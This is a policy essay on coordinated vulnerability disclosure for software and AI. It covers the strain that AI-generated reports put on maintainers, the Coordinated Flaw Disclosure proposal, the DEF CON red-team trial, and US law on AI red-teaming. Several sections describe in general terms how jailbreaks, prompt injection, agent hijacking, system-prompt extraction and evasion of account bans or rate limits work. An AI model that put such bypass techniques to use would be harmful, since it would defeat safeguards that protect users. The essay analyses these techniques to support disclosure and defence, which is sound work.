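Vendors can meet a 90-day deadline most of the time. The list can't show how much of this is due to the deadline, because there is no comparison group of similar flaws that Project Zero reported without one. Vendors may also give Project Zero's reports more attention than they would give reports from unknown researchers. For most entries, the team does not know when the fix first reached a user's device, which matters more to the user than when the vendor finished it.

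### Slow fixes, secrecy and narrow scopes

Vendors can be slow to fix even a dangerous flaw reported by a well-known team. Project Zero found such a flaw in an audio decoder that Dolby supplies to phone makers. Many Android phones decode incoming audio messages automatically, so an attacker could exploit the flaw without the owner touching the phone. Project Zero told Dolby on 26 June 2025 and made the flaw public on 15 October. Samsung was the first phone maker to patch it, 139 days after the report. Google patched its Pixel phones 54 days after Samsung.

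Project Zero puts part of the blame on Dolby's advisory, which described the flaw as a risk in combination with other known Pixel vulnerabilities, although the team had told Dolby that the flaw could be exploited on its own. Samsung rated the flaw Critical and Google rated it Moderate, though Google has since changed its rules to rate similar flaws Critical. Severity ratings determine which flaws are repaired first, and the companies that assign the ratings also have to do the repairs.

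Confidentiality terms can protect vendors that are slow to fix flaws. According to TechTarget, some organisations require finders to wait for a set period or give notice before publishing, while others forbid publication until the flaw is fixed. Without a deadline, such a ban lets the vendor postpone publication indefinitely by leaving the flaw unfixed. VulnCheck refuses to join programmes that forbid publication or try to control its work, but an individual who needs the reward is less able to refuse.

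Bounties also cover only what the company chooses to list. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in an old product or a supplier's component may earn nothing for it, and the company's promise of legal protection may not cover it either. Companies have practical reasons for these limits, since each category they add brings more reports to check and pay for. Longpre and colleagues found, for example, that Google's bounty for AI flaws accepts only three of the four categories of prompt attack that the company defines.

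### The load from AI since 2025

Coordinated disclosure relies on vendors having time to read the reports they receive. AI has made reports very easy to write, and the people who read them are struggling to keep up.

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program with many billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report that named a nonexistent function and included an invented record of a crash. Checking such reports wore out the project's volunteers, and curl ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

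The reports then improved. Stenberg says few are now nonsense, but there are far more of them, and good ones take longer to assess. Establishing whether a bug is really a security risk takes hours or even days for each one, and he thinks AI still judges this poorly. Many reports are duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code. Bugs are usually quick to fix, but few reports include a fix.

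Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security that shows how much cheaper it has become to scan software than to review the findings. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them came to $128,000 in labour, before any repairs.

Large companies also struggle to keep up with automated reports. Google temporarily stopped paying rewards for flaws in open-source software in October 2026 because its reviewers could not keep up, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) reports that a flood of AI-written reports hid a serious macOS flaw at Apple. CyberScoop's *Zero days, zero order* reports that MITRE has admitted it can't keep up with requests for the CVE list, and that Linus Torvalds has said much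 the same of the Linux kernel.

Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, estimates that useful and useless reports have both increased about tenfold. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) argues that hiring more people to sort the reports would not solve the problem, because triage is skilled work and easy to get wrong. If he is right about the useful reports, a company that closes its inbox will miss many real flaws.

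The flood of reports also weakens the reasons for keeping a report private. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), a former head of security for the Go programming language recalls teaching new colleagues that they owed researchers a response because a confidential report was a favour. It is less of a favour if ten other people can find the same flaw with the same tool. CERT/CC had already warned that an agreement between finder and vendor does not bind attackers, who may discover the flaw at any time. If attackers can now find flaws more easily, 90 days of secrecy protects users less. But overloaded vendors may need more time to produce fixes.

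Some organisations that use AI to find software flaws have begun to limit the burden on maintainers. Anthropic generally has a human researcher confirm each finding before it sends a report, and it labels findings that began with AI. It includes a possible patch when it has one, and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. The Open Source Security Foundation is working on rules for automated reports that arrive with a fix, according to its *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Maintainers would still have to check that the fix works.

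## Where does the comparison with software security hold and where does it fail?

On 28 October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence, which runs public tests of AI systems, held an online workshop on third-party AI evaluation. Several speakers came from software security, and they disagreed with others about how much of that field's practice would work for AI.

According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), many speakers at a workshop wanted legal and technical protection for evaluators, standard and coordinated processes, and shared terms. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft spoke, so some developers' staff may have agreed. But the organisers invited the speakers, and some of the organisers had proposed safe harbours that March, so the workshop is better evidence of what evaluators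 and their allies wanted than of opinion across the industry. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for security researchers, said that real examples of researchers being deterred would help the case for protection.

### Is AI just software?

Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd told the workshop that finding vulnerabilities in AI is very similar to finding them in software. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, went further and said that AI is software. She estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems.

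Jonathan Spring, then deputy chief AI officer at CISA, wanted organisations to manage AI vulnerabilities as part of ordinary cybersecurity. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues had earlier used thought experiments, in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), to explore what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers. They concluded that the numbers might help AI researchers and security staff talk to each other.

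Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, agreed that AI could borrow legal protections from software security, but she thought evaluation was harder for AI. AI systems are probabilistic, and the harm they do is hard to prevent because it is hard to identify what the harm is or how it happens. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had once worked as a penetration tester, hired by companies to break into their systems. That job had rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. When he found flaws in AI, he said, he wrote a research paper and put it online.

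The speakers were partly talking about different things. An AI product contains a model as well as databases, web servers and other conventional programs. In 2025 the hacking contest Pwn2Own added a category for AI. Trend Micro reports that the first findings in this category included a memory error in the database Redis and a flaw in Nvidia software that gave attackers extra privileges. Neither flaw involved a model's output, and the usual disclosure process suits both.

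McIlvenny's estimate attributes only about half of the vulnerabilities to careless programming. The estimate is her impression from the cases that reached her, and people may not think to report a biased or untruthful answer to a security team. She acknowledged that AI vulnerabilities are more complex, because the weakness may be in the model or in any of the software around it. The comparison with software is most doubtful for the model's own behaviour.

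### "Safety" and "security"

Ellis noticed that software researchers tend to say "security" where AI researchers say "safety". Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told the workshop that she uses "AI security" for protecting AI systems from the outside world and "AI safety" for protecting the outside world from AI. On these definitions, stealing a model is a security problem, and a chatbot inventing a criminal record is a safety problem.

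Many cases involve both security and safety. The researcher with the bomb story attacks a model's safeguards, which is a security matter, to see whether the model will give out information that could hurt people, which is a safety matter. A web page that hijacks an agent is an attack from outside, so Cohen would presumably call it a security problem, but OpenAI lists it under its Safety Bug Bounty. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a researcher who picks the wrong programme doesn't have to start again.

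McIlvenny urged the participants to fix problems and stop arguing about definitions. That is sensible advice for engineers, but it is harder for lawyers to follow because legal protection can depend on how research is defined. Geiger pointed out that existing legal protections cover security testing, and said the law should explicitly cover research into bias, discrimination, toxicity and other harmful outputs. Some company safe harbours also covered only security in 2024.

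### Flaws without a specification

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A finder can apply this definition without knowing what the vendor intended. For example, a printer that reveals its password to strangers has a vulnerability even if its manual describes that behaviour.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to judge. *To Err is AI*, by McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), discusses two incidents in which lawyers filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Nobody had attacked the chatbots, which are widely known to make mistakes. Without a statement of what the system is supposed to do, nobody can tell whether the lawyers ran into the normal error rate or a deeper problem that the developers should have found and disclosed.

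Developers could be required to state what each model is designed to do, so that evaluators can tell what counts as a flaw. Bug bounties already have scope documents. Microsoft's AI bounty, for example, excluded prompt injection unless it exposed another user's private information. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design, so the same behaviour can be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another. Meta, for example, published a detailed description of Llama 2, while the French company Mistral offered its first model as a base for other people's systems and promised very little.

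If a flaw is defined as a departure from the developer's stated policies, a developer that promises less will have fewer flaws. Including implied policies in the definition helps, because a company that advertises a chatbot to lawyers can hardly say it never intended the chatbot to be accurate about law. Someone still has to decide what the company implied, and it shouldn't be the company alone.

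### Failures that happen only sometimes

Most software bugs happen every time someone follows the same steps, but a model may answer a prompt badly once and then well ten times in a row. So a developer's employee who tries a reported prompt a few times and sees nothing wrong may close the report in good faith.

Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal record in 2% of the biographies it writes, and that requests are independent. The chance that *n* requests produce no invented record is 0.98 to the power of *n*. For 20 requests this is 67%, so the employee will probably see no problem. She needs 149 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one invented record.

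| True failure rate | Chance that 20 trials show no failure | Trials needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About one in a million | 5 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The developer can therefore reproduce the failure, but only as a rate across many trials. A useful report would give the number of trials and failures, and the model's version and settings. Small rates matter because so many people use these systems. At a 2% failure rate, a million requests for biographies would produce about 20,000 invented criminal records.

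Similar arithmetic applies to the 50% threshold in OpenAI's bounty for hijacked agents. If an evaluator's attack works in 14 of 20 trials (70%), an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence that the evaluator's attack qualifies. The threshold keeps reviewers from spending time on flukes, but it also excludes attacks that work one time in 50, which would still be useful to a criminal if thousands of agents read the same web page.

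Repeated trials can't remove every difficulty. Most people use commercial models over the internet, where the developer can change the model without telling them. Cattell and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can then reproduce the problem. Repeating a prompt also measures the failure rate for that prompt only. A researcher who asks for 200 biographies of people who share a name with a famous criminal will get a high failure rate that is weak evidence of how often the model fails for other people. The developer could reject her report for that reason, but it could also reject a sound report by citing usage data that only its own staff can see.

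### Fixes that are only partial

Attackers broke into websites for years with SQL injection. They typed text into a form, and the database mistook it for a command. Programmers learned to keep commands and data apart, and the attack is now rare. Prompt injection looks similar, but David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the same remedy is unavailable. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it has no built-in way to treat them differently. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. He advises limiting the damage, for example by not giving an agent that reads strangers' emails access to powerful tools.

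CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had reached a similar view in its 2022 report *Securing AI*. The report found that repairs to machine-learning systems often fix only part of a vulnerability and can make the system slower, more expensive or less accurate. It recommended that disclosures concentrate on ways to reduce the risk. Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

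Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work for organisations that do AI safety research, disagree with Google and say that some defences can block an entire class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Developers can also act fast. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the United States government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found an attack that could take over sessions of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. But the attack combined conventional software flaws with the hijacking of the agent, so repairing the conventional flaws may have been enough to stop it.

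Software vendors can't always fix a flaw completely either. Brother, for example, could only advise the owners of printers it had already sold. An AI developer has comparable options, such as retraining the model, adding a filter, removing one of an agent's permissions or warning its customers.

Developers have more difficulty confirming that a flaw is fixed in an AI model than in conventional software. If the developer of the biography chatbot makes a change and then sees no invented records in 149 trials, the failure rate is probably below 2%. But a chatbot that still fails once in a thousand requests would pass the same test 86% of the time. The problem may also return in the next version of the model, so the developer has to keep testing for it.

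OpenAI's safety bounty may reward reports of flaws outside its listed categories if they show a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition gives OpenAI's engineers reports they can use, but it favours flaws that resemble software bugs. A researcher may earn nothing for reporting a problem that OpenAI can't readily fix, even though users have the most reason to want to hear about such problems.

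### Who needs to know

Carlini told the workshop that he did not know whom to notify when a weakness lies in the interface through which other companies use a model. Such a weakness affects the developer and every business that has built a product on the model.

A researcher might find that a clinic's appointment assistant, which runs on a commercial model, sometimes gives one patient's details to another. The model's developer could retrain the model, the company that built the assistant could restrict which records the model can access, and the clinic could switch the assistant off. Of the three, the researcher may know only the clinic. She can't see which other clinics use the same assistant, or which other products share the weakness.

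Software security has decades of experience with flaws that can affect several vendors. For example, CERT/CC helped Trail of Bits alert seven makers of graphics processors. McIlvenny says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who report AI flaws often tell one vendor and don't check whether others have the same weakness. CERT/CC can check this and issue CVE numbers so that everyone affected hears about the flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that coordination centres label each report and let organisations subscribe to the labels. For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

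AI mostly lacks the institutions that software already has for coordinating disclosure, and some of the work will be harder. A software company can list the components in its product, so a coordinator can find other products that contain a faulty one. A component list would not show that a jailbreak works on models from two unrelated companies, so someone has to try it on both. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes jailbreaks of this kind as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". It also warns that modified copies of open-weight models are beyond anyone's control, so no coordinator could contact everyone who runs them.

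Contracts can also make it harder for researchers to warn other developers about a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the confidentiality terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks related to dangerous weapons leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks explicitly permits such warnings.

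Carlini's complaint was still valid a year after the workshop. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the address that xAI (now SpaceXAI) gave for such reports about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

### Does publication help attackers more?

When a researcher publishes a software flaw, users can install the patch or stop using the product. With a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers, the developer applies any fix for everyone, so users have nothing to install. Publishing the exact wording of a jailbreak therefore mainly helps people who want to copy it, which takes no technical skill.

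Working attacks have also become more dangerous. In 2022 CSET described attacks on machine learning as brittle and more useful as warnings than as practical threats, but that description is out of date. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models examined. It also cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

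Yet the developer's control over a hosted model also makes publication safer. Phone users may have to wait for the manufacturer to pass on a software fix, but a developer can fix a hosted model for everyone at once, so researchers can publish soon afterwards with less risk. Some have already followed the software timetable. A team that included Carlini found a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. The risk lasts longer for an open-weight model, because releasing a repaired version doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

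Users need some information even if there is no fix. A business deciding whether to let an agent read its email should know that a stranger's message might hijack the agent. CSET therefore recommended that disclosures inform users and their security staff as well as vendors. Users don't need a working attack to decide whether to give an agent this access.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping harmful outputs and full prompts confidential while allowing researchers to describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a deadline passes. This rule is sensible for information that could help someone build weapons. It would work badly for a claim that a hiring model discriminates, because readers need to see the examples to judge the claim, and an attacker gains little from them.

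None of these papers measures how often attackers use published jailbreaks, or how much faster developers act when publication is near. The evidence on software is contested, but researchers there have data on patch dates.

### Disputes about values

It is a question of fact whether a stranger can read a printer's password, but whether a chatbot's answer is harmful may depend on who asked and why. McGregor and colleagues, who judged reports in a public trial of flaw disclosure, found that a refusal could be the wrong response if the user had a harmless purpose. Laws and customs also differ. For example, a depiction of a religious figure may be taboo in one culture and celebrated in another.

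A developer's own aims can also conflict. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a system that is supposed to be politically neutral and to enforce rules of conduct. If one political group breaks the rules far more often, the system can't enforce them evenly and still remove the same number of posts from each side. A critic could truthfully report that the system removes more posts from one group, and the developer could reply, also truthfully, that it is working as intended.

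Software companies disagree about how severe flaws are, as Samsung and Google did over the one in Dolby's audio decoder. Software security has referees for some disputes. MITRE handles disagreements over CVE numbers, and bounty platforms offer appeals or mediation. A referee for AI disputes could ask only whether the system did what its developer promised, rather than rule on what speech is acceptable in general. This test works for a promise to block instructions for committing crimes, but less well for a promise to be "free of demographic bias", because reasonable people measure bias in different ways.

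Developers usually judge the severity of jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the criteria are often secret and differ between companies, and that developers have a motive to play down a successful attack. They want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. But experts would also need a common scale. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the NCSC and Britain's AI Security Institute still consider how to judge severity an open research question, especially when nobody knows how a model will be used.

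The comparison with software is weakest here. A fair procedure can give both sides a hearing, but software security has no agreed answer to the underlying moral question, so there is none to apply to AI.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Avijit Ghosh, who works on policy at the AI company Hugging Face, presented Coordinated Flaw Disclosure to the workshop. It is a redesign of the software disclosure process that he had published that February with Sven Cattell and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee. A researcher still reports privately to the developer first. The main changes are to how people decide whether the report describes a flaw.

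The process starts with an extended model card. A model card describes a model's purpose and performance, and the extended version sets out the intent and scope of the complete system. Intent includes measurable promises. The maker of a malware detector might promise to raise a false alarm on no more than 0.1% of harmless files and to miss no more than 10% of malicious ones. A fair sample in which the detector missed 30% would then be evidence of a flaw, but a single missed virus would not. Scope lists the known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within about a year. The card covers filters as well as the model, so hate speech that the model writes and a filter blocks is not a flaw.

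A researcher submits her prompts, the outputs and an argument that the outputs contradict the model card. Software then reruns the examples to check that the behaviour is real. If the developer accepts the report, it adds the examples to its own tests and reruns them regularly to catch the problem if it returns in a later version of the model.

The developer can reject a report because the examples don't support it, the behaviour is out of scope or the sample is misleading. The researcher can then appeal to an independent panel. If the developer says that its own data refute the report, the panel can ask to see the data, in confidence if necessary. Cattell and colleagues expect most cases to end without an appeal, as they do in software. They suggest that the expert panels others have proposed for AI audits could hear the appeals.

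The last change covers uses the developer did not plan for. If enough customers start using a model for something, that use becomes part of the card and researchers can report flaws in it. The developer would set a threshold, such as a percentage of users, and review it every few months. The panel could also recommend publishing a serious problem that remains out of scope.

In the example of the invented criminal record, suppose the card does not mention biographies. One false biography is not enough evidence, so the researcher requests biographies of 500 people chosen at random from a public list and finds ten false criminal records. The developer replies that it never offered the chatbot as a source of biographies. She appeals, and the panel asks how many customers use it for biographies. If the number is above the threshold, the developer has to add biographies to the card and deal with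 her report.

That outcome depends on the cooperation of the developer, which writes the model card, sets the threshold and holds the figures on use. Cattell and colleagues say that the developer is "required" to provide a card, but their proposal includes no way to enforce this, and they acknowledge that model cards have no standard form. A company that expects problems could promise little in its card and set a high threshold. The panel would be a check on the company only if it had the power to question both the promises and the threshold.

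### The DEF CON trial

The idea had its first public test in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The year before, the conference's AI Village had asked participants to find single examples of bad behaviour. In 2024 it wanted proper evaluations, according to its *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*. Participants tested OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard. Staff from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety-science organisation, acted as the vendor and judged the reports.

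Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Judges asked whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

Participants could learn to meet the higher standard. In *GRT2 Review*, Farley describes having a report returned, then resubmitting it with nine more prompts, the percentage of wrong answers and the disputed passage of the card. Many others needed similar help, and McGregor and colleagues say that the event would have failed if the judges could not have talked to people in person. A company that receives reports from strangers over the internet would find it much harder to give such help.

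The organisers also had to change the payments. On the first day they raised the reward for a systematic flaw tenfold to $500 and added a $50 reward for one good example, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. The smaller reward kept people interested but also drew a flood of individual jailbreaks, which participants could produce in bulk. By the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. Both the original standard and the later restriction annoyed one security engineer, but he went on to demonstrate systematic failures and won $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues recommend paying for single examples within limits.

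The most useful result came from a participant with a background in policy research. According to the model card, OLMo supported all common uses, which seemed to include legal advice. He showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes made it up. The organisers changed the card to exclude legal advice, the use that had got the two lawyers into trouble. This remedy is quick and warns users who read the card, but the model could still give the same bad advice to those who don't.

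The trial supported the decision to describe the whole system, not just the model. While processing reports, the judges discovered that the connection between OLMo and its filter was more permissive than they had expected. Participants could not have known this, so some of their reports were about how the organisers had set up the filter for the event.

Automated checking had mixed results. A log of every prompt and output stopped participants from hiding their failed attempts, which partly addresses the worry about selective evidence. But the automatic scoring tools confused people more than they helped, and participants had no way to label outputs by hand. Judges had to treat each report as a small scientific paper, and they consulted legal experts on some. McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers consider prohibiting uses they lack the expertise to assess.

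The people who ran the event, including Cattell and Ghosh, reported these findings, and the conditions were unusually favourable. The vendor was a non-profit that wanted to hear about flaws, and it had deliberately made claims in the model card that no model could meet. A commercial developer's lawyers would be unlikely to approve such a card. Volunteers helped participants argue with the judges, but the vendor's panel decided which reports to accept. Two days were also too short to see whether a new use would become common enough to be added to the card. The trial showed that outsiders can produce good statistical evidence of a flaw, but it hardly tested the parts of the design meant to restrain an unwilling developer.

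## Which laws could reach an AI evaluator, and which protect one?

Participants in the DEF CON trial had the organisers' permission to attack the model. A researcher who runs the same tests on a commercial chatbot without permission has to consider three kinds of United States law: the main anti-hacking statute, a copyright rule against breaking digital locks, and contract law. If a test produces illegal images, she may also commit a crime that the developer cannot excuse.

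### Anti-hacking law and "authorisation"

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. It applies to almost any computer connected to the internet. The Act doesn't define authorisation, and for years courts disagreed about whether people lose it when they break the rules of a website or an employer. On the broadest reading, a researcher who broke a chatbot's usage policy could be committing a crime.

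The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in exchange for money, using his own login to a police database. His department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three, holding that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. Van Buren was entitled to use the database, so searching it for a bad reason was not a crime under this Act. The majority pointed out that the government's reading would also have made it a crime to send a personal email from a work computer.

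The ruling helps the researcher with the bomb story. Her account lets her send prompts and read the answers. Her prompt breaks the usage policy, but she has not entered a part of the computer that is closed to her. Her defence is strong but not certain, because the Court declined in a footnote to decide whether only technical barriers can put information off limits or whether contracts and policies can too. A developer could still argue that its terms put the information off limits.

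AI tests are legally riskier when they reach other people's data. Suppose a researcher gets a clinic's AI appointment assistant to reveal another patient's records. She only typed a question, but the records were off limits to her, so a prosecutor could argue that she exceeded her authorized access. The same argument could apply if she hijacks a stranger's AI agent and has it send her his files. She can avoid most of this risk by testing with her own accounts and data.

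A researcher is also in a weaker position once a company has told her to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court decided that Power Ventures had broken the CFAA by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter withdrawing permission. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use doesn't by itself violate the CFAA. Someone who jailbreaks a model from an account in good standing therefore has a better defence than someone who opens a new account after a ban.

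The case closest to AI evaluation is *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), which concerned research much like testing a hiring model for bias. Academics wanted to create fictitious profiles on recruitment websites to find out whether the sites' algorithms discriminated, but the sites' terms prohibited false information. The academics asked a court to protect them from prosecution under the CFAA. The judge decided that breaking a public website's terms of service would not violate the CFAA. This was a trial court's decision, so other courts don't have to follow it.

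Companies can also sue under the CFAA. They usually have to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating and repairing the damage can count towards this, and a large developer could spend that much on staff time in a few days. It would still have to prove that the access was unauthorised, and *Van Buren* makes that harder too. The Court also observed that the Act's definition of loss focuses on technological harms, such as corrupted files, which ordinary prompts don't cause.

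### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases if the evidence shows the person was doing good-faith security research. It used the definition of such research that the Copyright Office had written for an exemption to the digital-locks rule.

A less well-known part of the policy may matter more to AI evaluators. The department said that breaking a website's terms of service is not enough to justify federal charges, and gave fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites as an example. This helps researchers whatever kind of flaw they are looking for. But the department treats access as unauthorised once a company has expressly withdrawn permission, for instance in a clear letter that the person has received and understood. A permanent ban notice might have the same effect.

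Tests for bias or harmful output may not qualify as security research, because the definition requires a "security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who tests whether a hiring model ranks women below equally qualified men, for example, isn't looking for a way to break in or steal data. The definition mentions safety, but only in describing what the results must be used for.

HackerOne (2025) raised this problem with the White House's science office in October 2025. It argued that researchers "remain exposed to legal risk" because the policy did not explicitly cover this kind of red teaming. It had already asked the department to add good-faith AI research on harms other than security, and it reported no action on the request. HackerOne's business is running testing programmes, so it would gain from wider protection, but its reading fits the policy's wording. Its submission is the latest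 evidence on whether the department has extended the policy, so a researcher who plans to rely on the policy in late 2026 should check the current text.

For ordinary prompting, the omission is probably less dangerous than HackerOne suggests. *Van Buren* makes it doubtful that such prompting is a crime, and the department has said it won't prosecute people merely for breaking terms of service. The omission matters more when a test reaches another person's data or continues after a company has withdrawn permission.

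Even a wider policy would only guide federal prosecutors, and would give researchers no right they could enforce in court. It wouldn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer-crime laws, or stop a company from suing. The department could also change it without Congress's approval.

### Copyright law and digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law, forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress was mainly worried about piracy of films and music. But copyright also protects software, so the rule can apply to someone who breaks the encryption on a program to look for flaws, even if she copies nothing illegally.

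Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption covers good-faith security research if the researcher lawfully acquired the device or has permission from the computer's owner or operator. Someone who tests a chatbot on its developer's servers without permission meets neither condition.

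In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research on bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and others supported it and asked that it also cover other harmful output, including sexual imagery and copyright infringement. A group of academics that included Shayne Longpre also took part. The Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of research on the safety and trustworthiness of AI.

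Opponents included an association of app makers, groups of copyright owners and the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They objected that the exemption could apply to almost any device with AI in it, including a disc player. They also said its supporters had not identified a digital lock that researchers needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the contracts people accept when they open accounts.

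The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusal in October 2024, giving her reasons in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The Library of Congress issued the final rule on 28 October. Perlmutter called the research socially important and said that refusal was no judgement on its merits. She thought it was probably lawful under copyright law, and that fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying, would favour the researchers if they copied anything protected. But she did not think section 1201 was hindering them.

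### Jailbreaks, new accounts and rate limits

Perlmutter analyzed only generative AI systems that customers use over the internet, because the evidence was about those. She then considered the techniques researchers use on them.

| Technique | Is it circumvention? | The Register's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | No | The researcher enters a valid login, so she doesn't bypass the login system, even if she breaks the terms |
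| Spacing out requests to stay under a rate limit | Probably not | This is closer to obeying the limit than evading it |
| Sending requests from changing internet addresses | Apparently not | The limit doesn't control access to a work, though there was little evidence to go on |
| Writing jailbreak prompts | Unlikely | The system appears to process them in the same way as other prompts |
| Retraining a model so that its safeguards weaken | Unlikely | Harmless retraining can weaken the safeguards too, so they are a poor kind of lock |
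| Breaking into the login system | Possibly | A password check is a standard example of a lock |

These conclusions depend on what counts as a lock under the statute. A measure counts only if, in normal operation, people must apply "information, or a process or a treatment" with the copyright owner's authority to gain access. A password is such information. A rate limit requires only that users not send too many requests, and anyone who waits can continue.

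Some AI companies filter a model's inputs or outputs to stop it from giving harmful answers, some add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, and most train the model to refuse. Perlmutter found that none of these safeguards works like a password, because users don't have to supply a secret to get an answer and a nearly unlimited variety of prompts gets past the filters. She added that nobody can draw a clear line between permitted and forbidden prompts, because filters make mistakes and people disagree about what is harmful.

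The most difficult example was a prompt ending in seemingly random text, which researchers had found could defeat a model's training. The bomb story would be an easier case. Perlmutter accepted that the random text came closer than any other jailbreak to traditional lock-breaking, but she thought it might not disable the safeguard any more than a cleverly worded story does.

She found only that opening new accounts falls outside section 1201, and noted that she was not approving the practice. A banned researcher who opens another account probably hasn't bypassed a digital lock, but she has breached her contract and weakened her defence under the CFAA.

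### Why the exemption failed

Supporters of the exemption had to show that section 1201 itself was deterring research or was likely to do so in the next three years, but their best evidence was about suspended accounts.

One study they cited, *MasterKey*, tested automated ways of writing jailbreaks. It left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments, partly because repeated attempts led to suspensions. Perlmutter agreed that suspensions had limited the research, but the paper did not mention any fear of the copyright rule. It also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

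Reid Southen's case did not persuade her either. After Midjourney banned him, he opened two more accounts and finished his work on copied images, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. She also pointed out that Longpre and colleagues gave no source for their statement that suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and did not compare that sum with a normal research budget.

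Perlmutter said that researchers don't always need a threatening letter to prove that a law deters them. But a claim under section 1201 looked so weak that she wanted a concrete example of research that people had abandoned because of it. The paper by Longpre and colleagues contained none. Harley Geiger appealed for such examples at that October's workshop, on the day the Librarian issued the rule.

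Unlike the Register, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that she has to consult, supported an exemption because it thought that using a jailbreak to extract a chatbot's system prompt would be circumvention. Many chatbots have a system prompt, which contains hidden instructions from the company that runs them, and the model is trained not to reveal it. NTIA agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits.

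NTIA also gave more weight to academics who said that section 1201 deterred them, apart from the risk of suspension. It argued that a contract may forbid the same research, but the penalty for breaking the contract may be lower than the penalty under section 1201, so a researcher might accept only the contract risk. That argument is reasonable, but the evidence better supported the Register's position, because the academics' statements did not identify any project that the rule had stopped.

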